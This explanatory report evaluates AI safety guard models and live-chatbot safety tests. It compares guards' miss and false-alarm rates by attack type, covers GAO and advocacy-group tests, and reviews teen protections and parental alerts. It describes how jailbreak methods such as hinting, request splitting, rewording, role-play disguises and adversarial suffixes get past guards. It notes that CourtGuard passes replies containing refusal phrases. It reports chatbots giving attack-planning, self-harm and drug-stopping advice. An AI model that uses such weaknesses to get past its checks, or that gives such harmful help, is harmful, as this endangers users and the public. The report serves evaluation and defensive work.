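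Other guards have smaller gaps between their scores on requests and replies. The largest Qwen3Guard model scores 88.9 on requests and 78.9 on replies, WildGuard scores 88.9 and 75.4, and Llama Guard 4 scores 73.0 and 66.4. HaloGuard's gap is larger because its input guard scores higher than all three on requests, but its output guard scores lower than most rival guards on replies.

Still, replies are probably harder to judge than requests. An input guard can learn to recognize features that disguised requests often have, such as a role for the chatbot to play or an elaborate fictional setting. The reply may have no such features, and whether it is harmful depends on how much usable detail it contains. Even the people who labeled WildGuardTest agreed slightly less often about replies than about requests.

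### Harmful replies in a Russian test

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares 15 guards, including the team's own, on Russian requests and replies. The team wrote the test set, which pairs harmful items with harmless ones on related topics, such as fascism and the history of fascism. To disguise a request, they changed the text's spelling or appearance but kept its meaning. They did not disguise the replies.

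| Guard | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8 billion parameters) | 8% | 15% | 5% | 26% |
| Shieldstral | 13% | 24% | 8% | 34% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 10% | 16% | 11% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 43% | 38% | 8% | 66% |
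| Llama Guard 4 | 38% | 16% | 24% | 69% |

All six guards missed a larger share of harmful replies than of harmful requests, whether or not the requests were disguised. Disguising requests lowered Llama Guard 4's miss rate on harmful ones from 38% to 16%, but the same disguises raised its false-alarm rate on harmless ones from 7% to 24%. It probably flags text partly because the text looks strange, which would also make it flag people who type carelessly or use unusual spelling.

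The miss rates for replies are uncertain because only about 61 of the 945 replies are harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed about 40 of those and HiveTraceGuard-Pro about 10. The true miss rate on similar replies could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 76% for Llama Guard 3, and from 9% to 28% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two guards is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 differ by only about two replies, which is too few to show which one misses less.

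The method also made the task harder than it would be in a real product. The researchers gave each guard the reply alone, as if a user had written it, so the guard couldn't use the question to interpret the reply. This may have affected some guards more than others.

Oblakov and colleagues also used this test set to make decisions while developing their guard, which gives their guard an advantage over the others. On the English replies in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which an outside team wrote, most of the other guards scored higher than HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The two main Llama Guard models also did badly there, with F1 scores of 64 and 63 against 80 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. They missed about half of the harmful replies in the English benchmarks described earlier too, so their weakness isn't specific to Russian or to Oblakov's test set.

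### Results by kind of attack

A guard's average miss rate can hide a serious weakness against one kind of attack. *CourtGuard* gives separate results for several known attack methods, using replies that came mostly from older open models in Meta's Llama 2 family. Three people labeled each reply using the MLCommons policy. The table below shows the share of harmful replies that each guard missed. It leaves out one attack method because the published results for that method are identical to another's, which suggests a copying error.

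| What the attack does | Harmful replies | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | WildGuard | CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at the goal without stating it | 74 | 84% | 18% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Splits the request into parts | 54 | 26% | 13% | 11% | 20% | 2% |
| Uses another model to reword the request | 69 | 32% | 22% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Surrounds the request with machine-written text | 54 | 20% | 13% | 9% | 4% | 11% |
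| Adds a machine-made string of characters | 40 | 5% | 12.5% | 10% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Tailors the request to one chatbot | 50 | 6% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| *All harmful replies in the test* | 345 | 34% | 21% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| *False-alarm rate on safe replies* | | 37% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 11% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 84% of the replies to requests that only hinted at their goal, but just 5% of the replies to requests with an added string of characters. Llama Guard 4 catches far more of the replies to hinted requests, but it missed half of the replies to requests tailored to one chatbot, compared with 6% for Llama Guard 3. An update can therefore leave a product more exposed to some attacks, even if the guard's average improves.

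The labels for hinting attacks are less reliable than the others. All three annotators agreed on only 64% of those replies, compared with 88% on average, so some of the misses in that row may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

CourtGuard had the lowest overall miss rate in a comparison run by its own developers. One language model argues that a reply is harmful and another defends it, using passages from the policy, and a third role gives the verdict. CourtGuard needs several model calls for each reply, so it is slower than an ordinary classifier. It also raised more false alarms than gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 10% of harmful replies.

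The 10% figure for gpt-oss-safeguard depends heavily on the policy. The researchers gave the guard instructions matching the MLCommons policy, which the annotators also used. On 300 items from JailJudge, a separate collection of attacks and replies, the same guard missed 31% of the harmful ones. WildGuard missed 3% there, although its policy is fixed and it takes no written instructions.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on requests, using two of the kinds of attack in the CourtGuard test. The guard missed 24% of requests that another model had reworded and 7% of those with an added string of characters. In the CourtGuard test, it missed 32% and 5% of replies. The two studies used different specific attacks and tested the guard on different text, so their agreement is good evidence that Llama Guard 3 misses fluent rewording more often than visibly strange text.

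### Teaching a guard to recognize disguises

Lin and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness with a small amount of training. Their guard, Reflect-Guard, is a version of Llama Guard 3 that writes a short analysis of a request before giving its verdict. They trained it on 1,000 requests with example analyses written by another language model, then tested it on WildGuardTest. In that test set, 796 requests have an adversarial disguise such as role-play, and some of these are harmless.

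Recall on the disguised harmful requests rose from 51.3% to 92.1%, while precision fell from 84.5% to 71.0%. The published rates imply that there were about 341 harmful and 455 harmless requests with disguises, which makes it possible to estimate the false-alarm rates:

| Version | Disguised harmful requests missed | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49% | 7% |
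| Trained on verdicts alone | 15% | 17% |
| Trained on analyses and verdicts (Reflect-Guard) | 8% | 28% |

Reflect-Guard catches about 139 more attacks than the original guard, but it also interrupts about 96 more harmless requests. One of its false alarms was a story set at a cybersecurity competition. The guard seems to have learned to treat a fictional setting or a professional role as suspicious in itself. These features often indicate a harmful request in a collection of attacks, but much less often among ordinary users.

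Most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the written analysis. Training on the same 1,000 requests with verdicts alone raised recall to 84.5%, while instructing the original guard to write an analysis didn't help. Adding the analysis to the training reduced misses further but caused more false alarms. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of the same shape, as in the earlier threshold example, the two trained versions separate disguised harmful requests from disguised harmless ones almost equally well, but Reflect-Guard flags more of both.

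Lin and colleagues argue that the analysis does more than lower the threshold for flagging, because Reflect-Guard flagged fewer undisguised requests than the version trained on verdicts alone. That is a fair point, but it means that the analysis changed how readily the guard flags disguised requests. A company might get a similar result by training on verdicts alone and lowering the threshold for requests that look disguised.

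Half of the training requests came from the same project as WildGuardTest, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks. On a second test of 282 attacks, Reflect-Guard caught 98.2% and the original guard caught 89.7%, but the version trained on verdicts alone caught all of them. That test contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### What guards add to a whole chatbot

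A guard model may catch most attacks in a test but add little protection if the chatbot would have refused them anyway. To measure how much it adds, researchers need to run the same attacks with and without the guard and judge the replies users would receive.

Reza and colleagues ran 280 attacks on KrishokTech, their farming chatbot, and used fixed rules to judge whether each reply was harmful:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share |
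|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions to the model | 147 | 52.5% |
| Safety instructions to the model | 30 | 10.7% |
| Safety instructions and an input guard | 13 | 4.6% |

The largest improvement came from rewriting the model's instructions, which stopped 117 of the successful attacks. The input guard would have stopped 17 of the remaining 30. The researchers calculated the last row by checking which of the 280 requests the guard blocked, without running the model again. The dosage verifier was switched off, so the test doesn't show what an output guard would have added.

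KrishokTech's input guard looks for patterns that indicate dangerous chemicals, poisoning or a crisis. It first converts informal spellings and Bengali written in Latin letters into standard terms. The guard caught all 85 high-risk requests written in such forms, compared with one without the conversion step, and flagged none of 15 harmless questions. The researchers created the 85 requests themselves, and 15 harmless questions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10% or more.

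Zhou and colleagues tested their SAFESHIELD system on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful requests, while the unprotected model refused 69.0%. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.5% for the unprotected model. SAFESHIELD therefore stopped 38 more harmful requests and 18 more harmless ones.

NeMo Guardrails blocked only 52.0% of the harmful requests in the same test, although it was protecting the same model. Adding a guard is unlikely to have made the model much less safe. The researchers may have counted only NeMo's own blocks and not the model's refusals, in which case the 52.0% and 69.0% measure different things. The comparison with the unprotected model is therefore more informative than the comparison with NeMo.

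A second experiment separated the contributions of SAFESHIELD's input and output checks. The researchers sent the system 400 harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Checks switched on | Successful attacks out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 66 |
| Output only | 27 |
| Input only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The output check looks useless when the input check is on, because only one attack is left for it to stop. Alone, it prevents about three-fifths of the harmful replies. An output check is therefore most valuable against attacks that the input check fails to recognize, and this test contained almost none. The researchers' own set of 600 scenarios is more difficult and leaves more for an output check to do. It includes reworded attacks, and the complete system correctly handled 81% of its 240 harmful or adversarial requests.

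In *HarmBench*-style tests, a harmful answer usually comes straight from the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) tested NVIDIA's research assistant, which searches for sources and writes a report in several stages. The test used 2,200 attacks, 200 in each of 11 categories of harm. With no added defenses, 24% of the attacks succeeded, as judged by a general-purpose language model.

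The team planned to protect the assistant with safety instructions and the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which would check the final report. When they used that guard as the judge instead, it rated 21% of the attacks as successful. If the first judge's figure of 24% was right, the guard could have caught at most 21 of every 24 successful attacks, missing at least one in eight. It would have missed more if it flagged some reports that the first judge rated safe. The judges were unreliable, since the three models the researchers considered for the role agreed only 66% of the time.

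Ghosh and colleagues also tested safety instructions without a guard model against attacks that tried to place unwanted links or text in the report. The instructions cut the average risk score by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. The average matters less to an attacker who needs only one success, because they can keep trying until an attack works.

### Attacks that seek bad medical advice

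A guard's miss rate on dangerous medical advice depends on whether the test counts that advice as harmful. *CourtGuard* describes a test item from JailJudge in which a user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The chatbot explains how to mix them and says the treatment can help regulate blood sugar. JailJudge labels the reply safe, so a guard that passes it is scored as correct. *CourtGuard* argues that the reply is unsafe because it presents false medical information as fact. Someone with diabetes who followed it instead of taking insulin could become seriously ill.

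Most of the attacks in the CourtGuard test were designed to obtain forbidden content, so they don't show whether a guard can recognize a wrong treatment. The tests of output verifiers described earlier didn't measure wrong advice elicited by an attacker either. An attacker could also plant false medical instructions in a document that the chatbot reads. Oblakov and colleagues don't include planted instructions that their guard never sees among the threats it covers.

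### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In nearly all of these tests, researchers chose the attacks in advance, tried each one once, and did not revise any that were blocked. This makes the results easy to reproduce and lets researchers compare guards on the same material. The results also give a reasonable idea of how a guard will perform against people who copy published attacks unchanged.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a guard, even if the attacker learns nothing from each block. Reflect-Guard caught 92.1% of disguised requests. If a guard catches that share and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all ten attempts is 0.921¹⁰, or about 44%, so at least one gets through about 56% of the time. The attacker still has to get a harmful answer from the model and past any output guard. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each block which features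 trigger the guard, will probably need fewer attempts than this calculation suggests.

The word "adaptive" can be misleading in published results. In the CourtGuard test, the attacks tailored to one chatbot adapted to that chatbot's responses, not to the guards. WildGuard missed only 2% of the resulting replies, but that doesn't show how many it would miss if attackers were trying to get past it. Oblakov and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks on their guard.

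Knowing how a guard works can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test barely covers. To save computation, CourtGuard automatically passes any reply that contains a standard refusal phrase. This barely lowers its scores if most such replies are real refusals, but it can let through replies that refuse and then comply. An earlier version of HaloGuard 2.0 had trouble with the same kind of reply, and with harmful content that followed a long harmless opening. Lenin and colleagues addressed the first problem by adding training examples and the second by changing how the guard reads long replies.

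In adaptive tests, skilled people with enough time have generally been able to get past even strong guards, as they did in the human red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers. For this reason, the HaloGuard team runs a weekly competition in which outsiders attack a system protected by both its guards. Participants have four days to submit attacks, and the team spends the next three days retraining the guards on the successful ones. The team assigns each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. If that was the output guard, the team adds the harmful reply to that guard's training data, paired with a safe reply to the same request.

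## What tests of live chatbots have found

A live chatbot combines guards, the model's trained refusals and any action the company takes against suspicious accounts. Testers can measure how often harmful suggestions get past all of these protections by using the product as a customer would and recording the replies. Government auditors, campaign groups and academics have done this since 2025. They have found that safeguards trigger often but harmful replies still get through, at rates that vary widely with the product, the questions and the scoring rule.

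### Covert tests by US auditors

In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that the investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot gave them usable attack information in under 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the attack plans largely viable.

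GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between chatbots. GAO assessed only whether the information could help someone plan an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explains that GAO did not test every instruction or try to show that an attack would succeed.

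The investigators beat all four chatbots. With only an even chance against each one, they would have done this about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so their real chance was probably better than even. The result doesn't show how a less skilled or less patient person would do, or which chatbot is easiest to defeat.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots helped compared with ordinary web searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. The lack of a comparison weakens GAO's claim that the chatbots assembled existing information within hours instead of weeks or months, because nobody timed a similar team working without a chatbot.

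The conventional bomb and the grid attack in GAO's scenarios don't clearly fall within the subjects that Anthropic's weapons classifiers cover. GAO's result is therefore better evidence about chatbots' safeguards for dangerous subjects in general than about the safeguards that companies have worked on hardest.

### Three replies out of 325

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and said three responses fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was 0.9%. GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar count from a company he did not name, which sorted more than 300 exchanges roughly equally into harmless answers, refusals, and redirections toward something safer.

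The investigators still got what they wanted. A persistent user can ignore many refusals and keep the few replies that help. A user can also build a plan from answers that individually break no rule, and a guard that checks one exchange at a time can't detect this.

That second possibility is also behind OpenAI's main complaint about the report, that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience in putting the plans together. GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

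OpenAI then replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. This is some evidence of improvement, but a replay sends the same messages regardless of the replies, and investigators would have changed their next message after a new refusal. Giving a new team another 12 hours with the new model would be a fairer test.

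All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, when the investigators tested the consumer models then available. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the ChatGPT version tested was old, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to quoting the 12-hour figure as current, but a weaker one to GAO's general finding, because the UK's AI Security Institute also got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

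SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If so, the same requests from a free account might have met stricter checks, and a single test can't measure the protection every user gets.

### Ten chatbots and two fictional teenagers

GAO could not compare products because it used random assignment. Comparison is easier in a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, because all the chatbots faced the same kinds of request. In late 2025, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. They published results from more than 700 responses on March 11, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots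 will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped most often, in 100% of responses, followed by Meta AI at 97%. Only My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, which it did in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

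If the researchers divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave about 70. Perplexity and Meta AI would then differ by only about two responses, which means very little. The difference between those two and Claude is much too large to be luck, even allowing for the dependence between responses from the same conversation.

Some of the help was easily found information, such as maps, and in another conversation a chatbot could reasonably supply a map of a public building. But the researchers had written clues to the user's motives into these conversations, including racist and antisemitic remarks. Those clues were good reason for refusal by a system that considers earlier messages, as an exchange classifier does.

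Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU project, concludes in a note on the Center's presentation of the study that Claude's refusals show effective safeguards are technically possible. That follows, but the study measured only how chatbots respond to would-be attackers. To find out how the refusals affect other users, the researchers would have needed to send harmless requests as well, perhaps from a student writing about school security.

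### ChatGPT with a 13-year-old's account

The Center published a second study, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. It examined ChatGPT for Teens, the protections OpenAI had launched in August for users aged 13 to 17. The researchers registered four accounts to 13-year-olds, in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They then asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drug use.

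About 41% of the researchers' questions received a harmful response, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un "adolescente"*. Questions about eating disorders had the highest rate, at 50%. The overall figure rose to 82% when the researchers included attempts to get around the safeguards. These were simple attempts that a teenager might think of, such as giving a false reason for asking. If the researchers made them only where the first answer had been safe, the 82% includes the original 41%, and the attempts worked on about 69% of the remaining questions (41 ÷ 59).

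The figures depend on a strict scoring rule. The Center counted a response as harmful if it instructed or encouraged the user, gave other information that could enable the behavior, or presented the behavior as positive or normal. Such a response counted as harmful even if the chatbot also gave a warning or crisis notice, which it often did, frequently in the same response. Follow-up questions usually led to a refusal or a longer, harmless answer. OpenAI replied that the method doesn't reflect typical use and that the Center doesn't apply it consistently across AI products.

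The Center for Countering Digital Hate's first study of ChatGPT, from August 2025, found that 53% of responses were harmful, compared with the later 41%. According to the Center's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the researchers wrote 60 prompts for three fictional teenagers and sent each one 20 times through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use, which gave 1,200 responses. The API lacks some of the consumer app's protections, so the fall from 53% to 41% may reflect the change in how prompts were sent as much as any improvement.

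Another limitation is that the 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts, each sent 20 times. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but doesn't test new kinds of question. The margin of error could therefore be as large as 13 percentage points, compared with about three for 1,200 separate prompts.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, made a more careful comparison. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then sent the same prompts again after the teen protections launched, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. It reliably refused explicit sexual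 roleplay, but some other protections got worse. The before-and-after design can't rule out that OpenAI changed the underlying model during the same weeks.

The teen protections also apply only to users ChatGPT has identified as teenagers. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from behavior, but the institute's accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot's replies acknowledged that age.

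### A helpline and dangerous information together

When a chatbot responds both well and badly in the same conversation, its score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Researchers at the Medical University of Wrocław in Poland simulated seven-day conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Replika, playing people with depression and worsening suicidal thoughts. On the sixth day, they tried to get information that could make a suicide attempt easier. They succeeded in six of nine tries with ChatGPT, seven with DeepSeek and eight with Replika, according to BNT News' *Защо изкуственият интелект не може да замени психотерапевта*. With nine tries each, the results are too close to rank the chatbots.

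ChatGPT gave information about crisis support in all nine of those conversations. It would pass every time if a tester checked only for the crisis notice that California's law requires, but it would fail six times under the Center's rule. The Center's rule seems to be the better test, since including a phone number doesn't make harmful information in the same reply safe.

In the Wrocław team's second study, which simulated people with psychosis, Replika gave potentially harmful advice about stopping prescribed antipsychotic drugs in 37% of conversations and DeepSeek did so in 21%. The researchers recorded no such advice from ChatGPT. Lists of forbidden topics tend to leave out this kind of harm. A user who takes this advice could become seriously ill, even if nothing in the conversation resembles an attack.

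Subtle signs of mental illness are harder for chatbots to recognize than explicit ones. Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions common among young people.

### Parental alerts that didn't arrive

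Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to get an alert when ChatGPT detects serious danger. In an earlier test by Common Sense Media, alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. In the Center's November study, the alerts failed in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert came.

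OpenAI disputes the institute's result. It told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, which the company attributes to security and scale. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked long enough and that none of those produced a timely alert.

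The institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. It suspects that the system relies more on accumulated history than on the severity of any one message. Such a design would reduce false alerts, but it would also miss a child who mentions a plan for the first time, which may be when a parent most needs to know.

*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that 450 test prompts triggered two alerts to parents. This ratio isn't the share of emergencies the system caught, because one alert can cover a conversation of many prompts and some prompts may not have warranted an alert. The number of conversations that should have produced an alert would be a better denominator.

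### What companies publish about real use

Outside testers choose their own scenarios, so they can't show how often ordinary users receive harmful suggestions. Only chatbot companies have the conversations needed to measure this, and the figures they publish mostly measure something else.

OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If each response failed independently, the chance of at least one violation in a conversation with 20 responses would fall from about 95% with the earlier model to 18% with the newer ones. Real failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make both chances lower.

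OpenAI's 99% figure and the Center's finding of 41% harmful responses can both be correct. OpenAI graded responses in simulated conversations against its own policies. The Center chose prompts likely to reveal problems and counted a response as harmful if it contained any enabling information. Grading the same responses both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the grading rule and how much from the prompts.

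OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, published in October 2026, describes real conversations. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user stopped or paused within five minutes. There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many would have stopped anyway. None of these figures measures how often the replies were harmful.

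The company also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Like the count of crisis notices that California will require, this figure doesn't show how many cases the company missed. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred posed a real threat.

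A company could estimate the rate of harmful suggestions in real use by having people grade a random sample of conversations, including those that no guard flagged. The sample would have to be large, because if one reply in 1,000 were harmful, 10,000 replies would include only about ten harmful ones.

### Which layer failed?

A harmful reply in a live test shows that the system as a whole failed, but it rarely shows which part failed. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes protections at several stages, from the model's design and training to monitoring after release. Outside testers can't observe these protections separately. The table shows three invented systems that would all give harmful replies to 41% of requests.

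| System | Input guard passes | Model answers harmfully | Output guard misses | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no effective guards | 100% | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| Weaker model with an output guard | 100% | 82% | 50% | 41% |
| Weaker model with an input guard | 50% | 82% | 100% | 41% |

The developer of the first system should consider adding a guard, and the developers of the other two might do better to retrain the model. They could not tell which remedy to prefer from the 41% figure alone.

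Testers have some clues about which safeguard acted. In the CNN study, Claude's refusals often discouraged the user and offered crisis resources suited to the conversation. This suggests that the model wrote them, because a guard that blocks a reply usually produces a standard message. Text that appears and later vanishes suggests an output guard or later monitoring, but not conclusively. In GAO's tests, two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. If it was a safeguard, it acted after the investigators had already read the text.

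If a consumer app and a developer API run the same model, any difference between their results must come from the instructions, settings and guards around it. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, used 420 multi-step attacks in English and French on both developer and consumer systems. The share of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer one. Those two figures can't isolate the effect of the instructions, settings and guards, since the systems may run different companies' models.

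Testers can observe some layers of checking directly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) first refined a set of test conversations through the API. Trained testers then repeated them in the consumer app on a child's account while monitoring the linked parent's inbox. They could therefore check the chatbot's replies separately from whether the parent received an alert. A missing alert could still mean either that no classifier flagged the conversation or that a later step discarded the flag.

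Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used formal notices to require the companies behind four companion chatbots, including Character.AI and Nomi, to describe in detail their safety systems, processes and resources, which testers can't see.

Even with a full record, it may not be possible to trace a failure to a single layer of checks. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had used ChatGPT to discuss scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. The teenager kept using ChatGPT through a second account, including to ask practical questions about firearms, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. OpenAI found the second account only after she was identified as the shooter, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed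 weapons* (2026).

Detection worked at least once, on the first account. The failures came afterwards, in the decision about the police and in not linking the two accounts. On the second account, the chatbot answered questions that a lawful gun owner might also ask, so a guard that judged each reply separately could have passed many of its answers. She might still have attacked without the chatbot's help.

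OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This addresses part of the problem, because the system would no longer treat each question in isolation. It would not help when someone opens a new account, because the chats with the warning signs would be in the old one.
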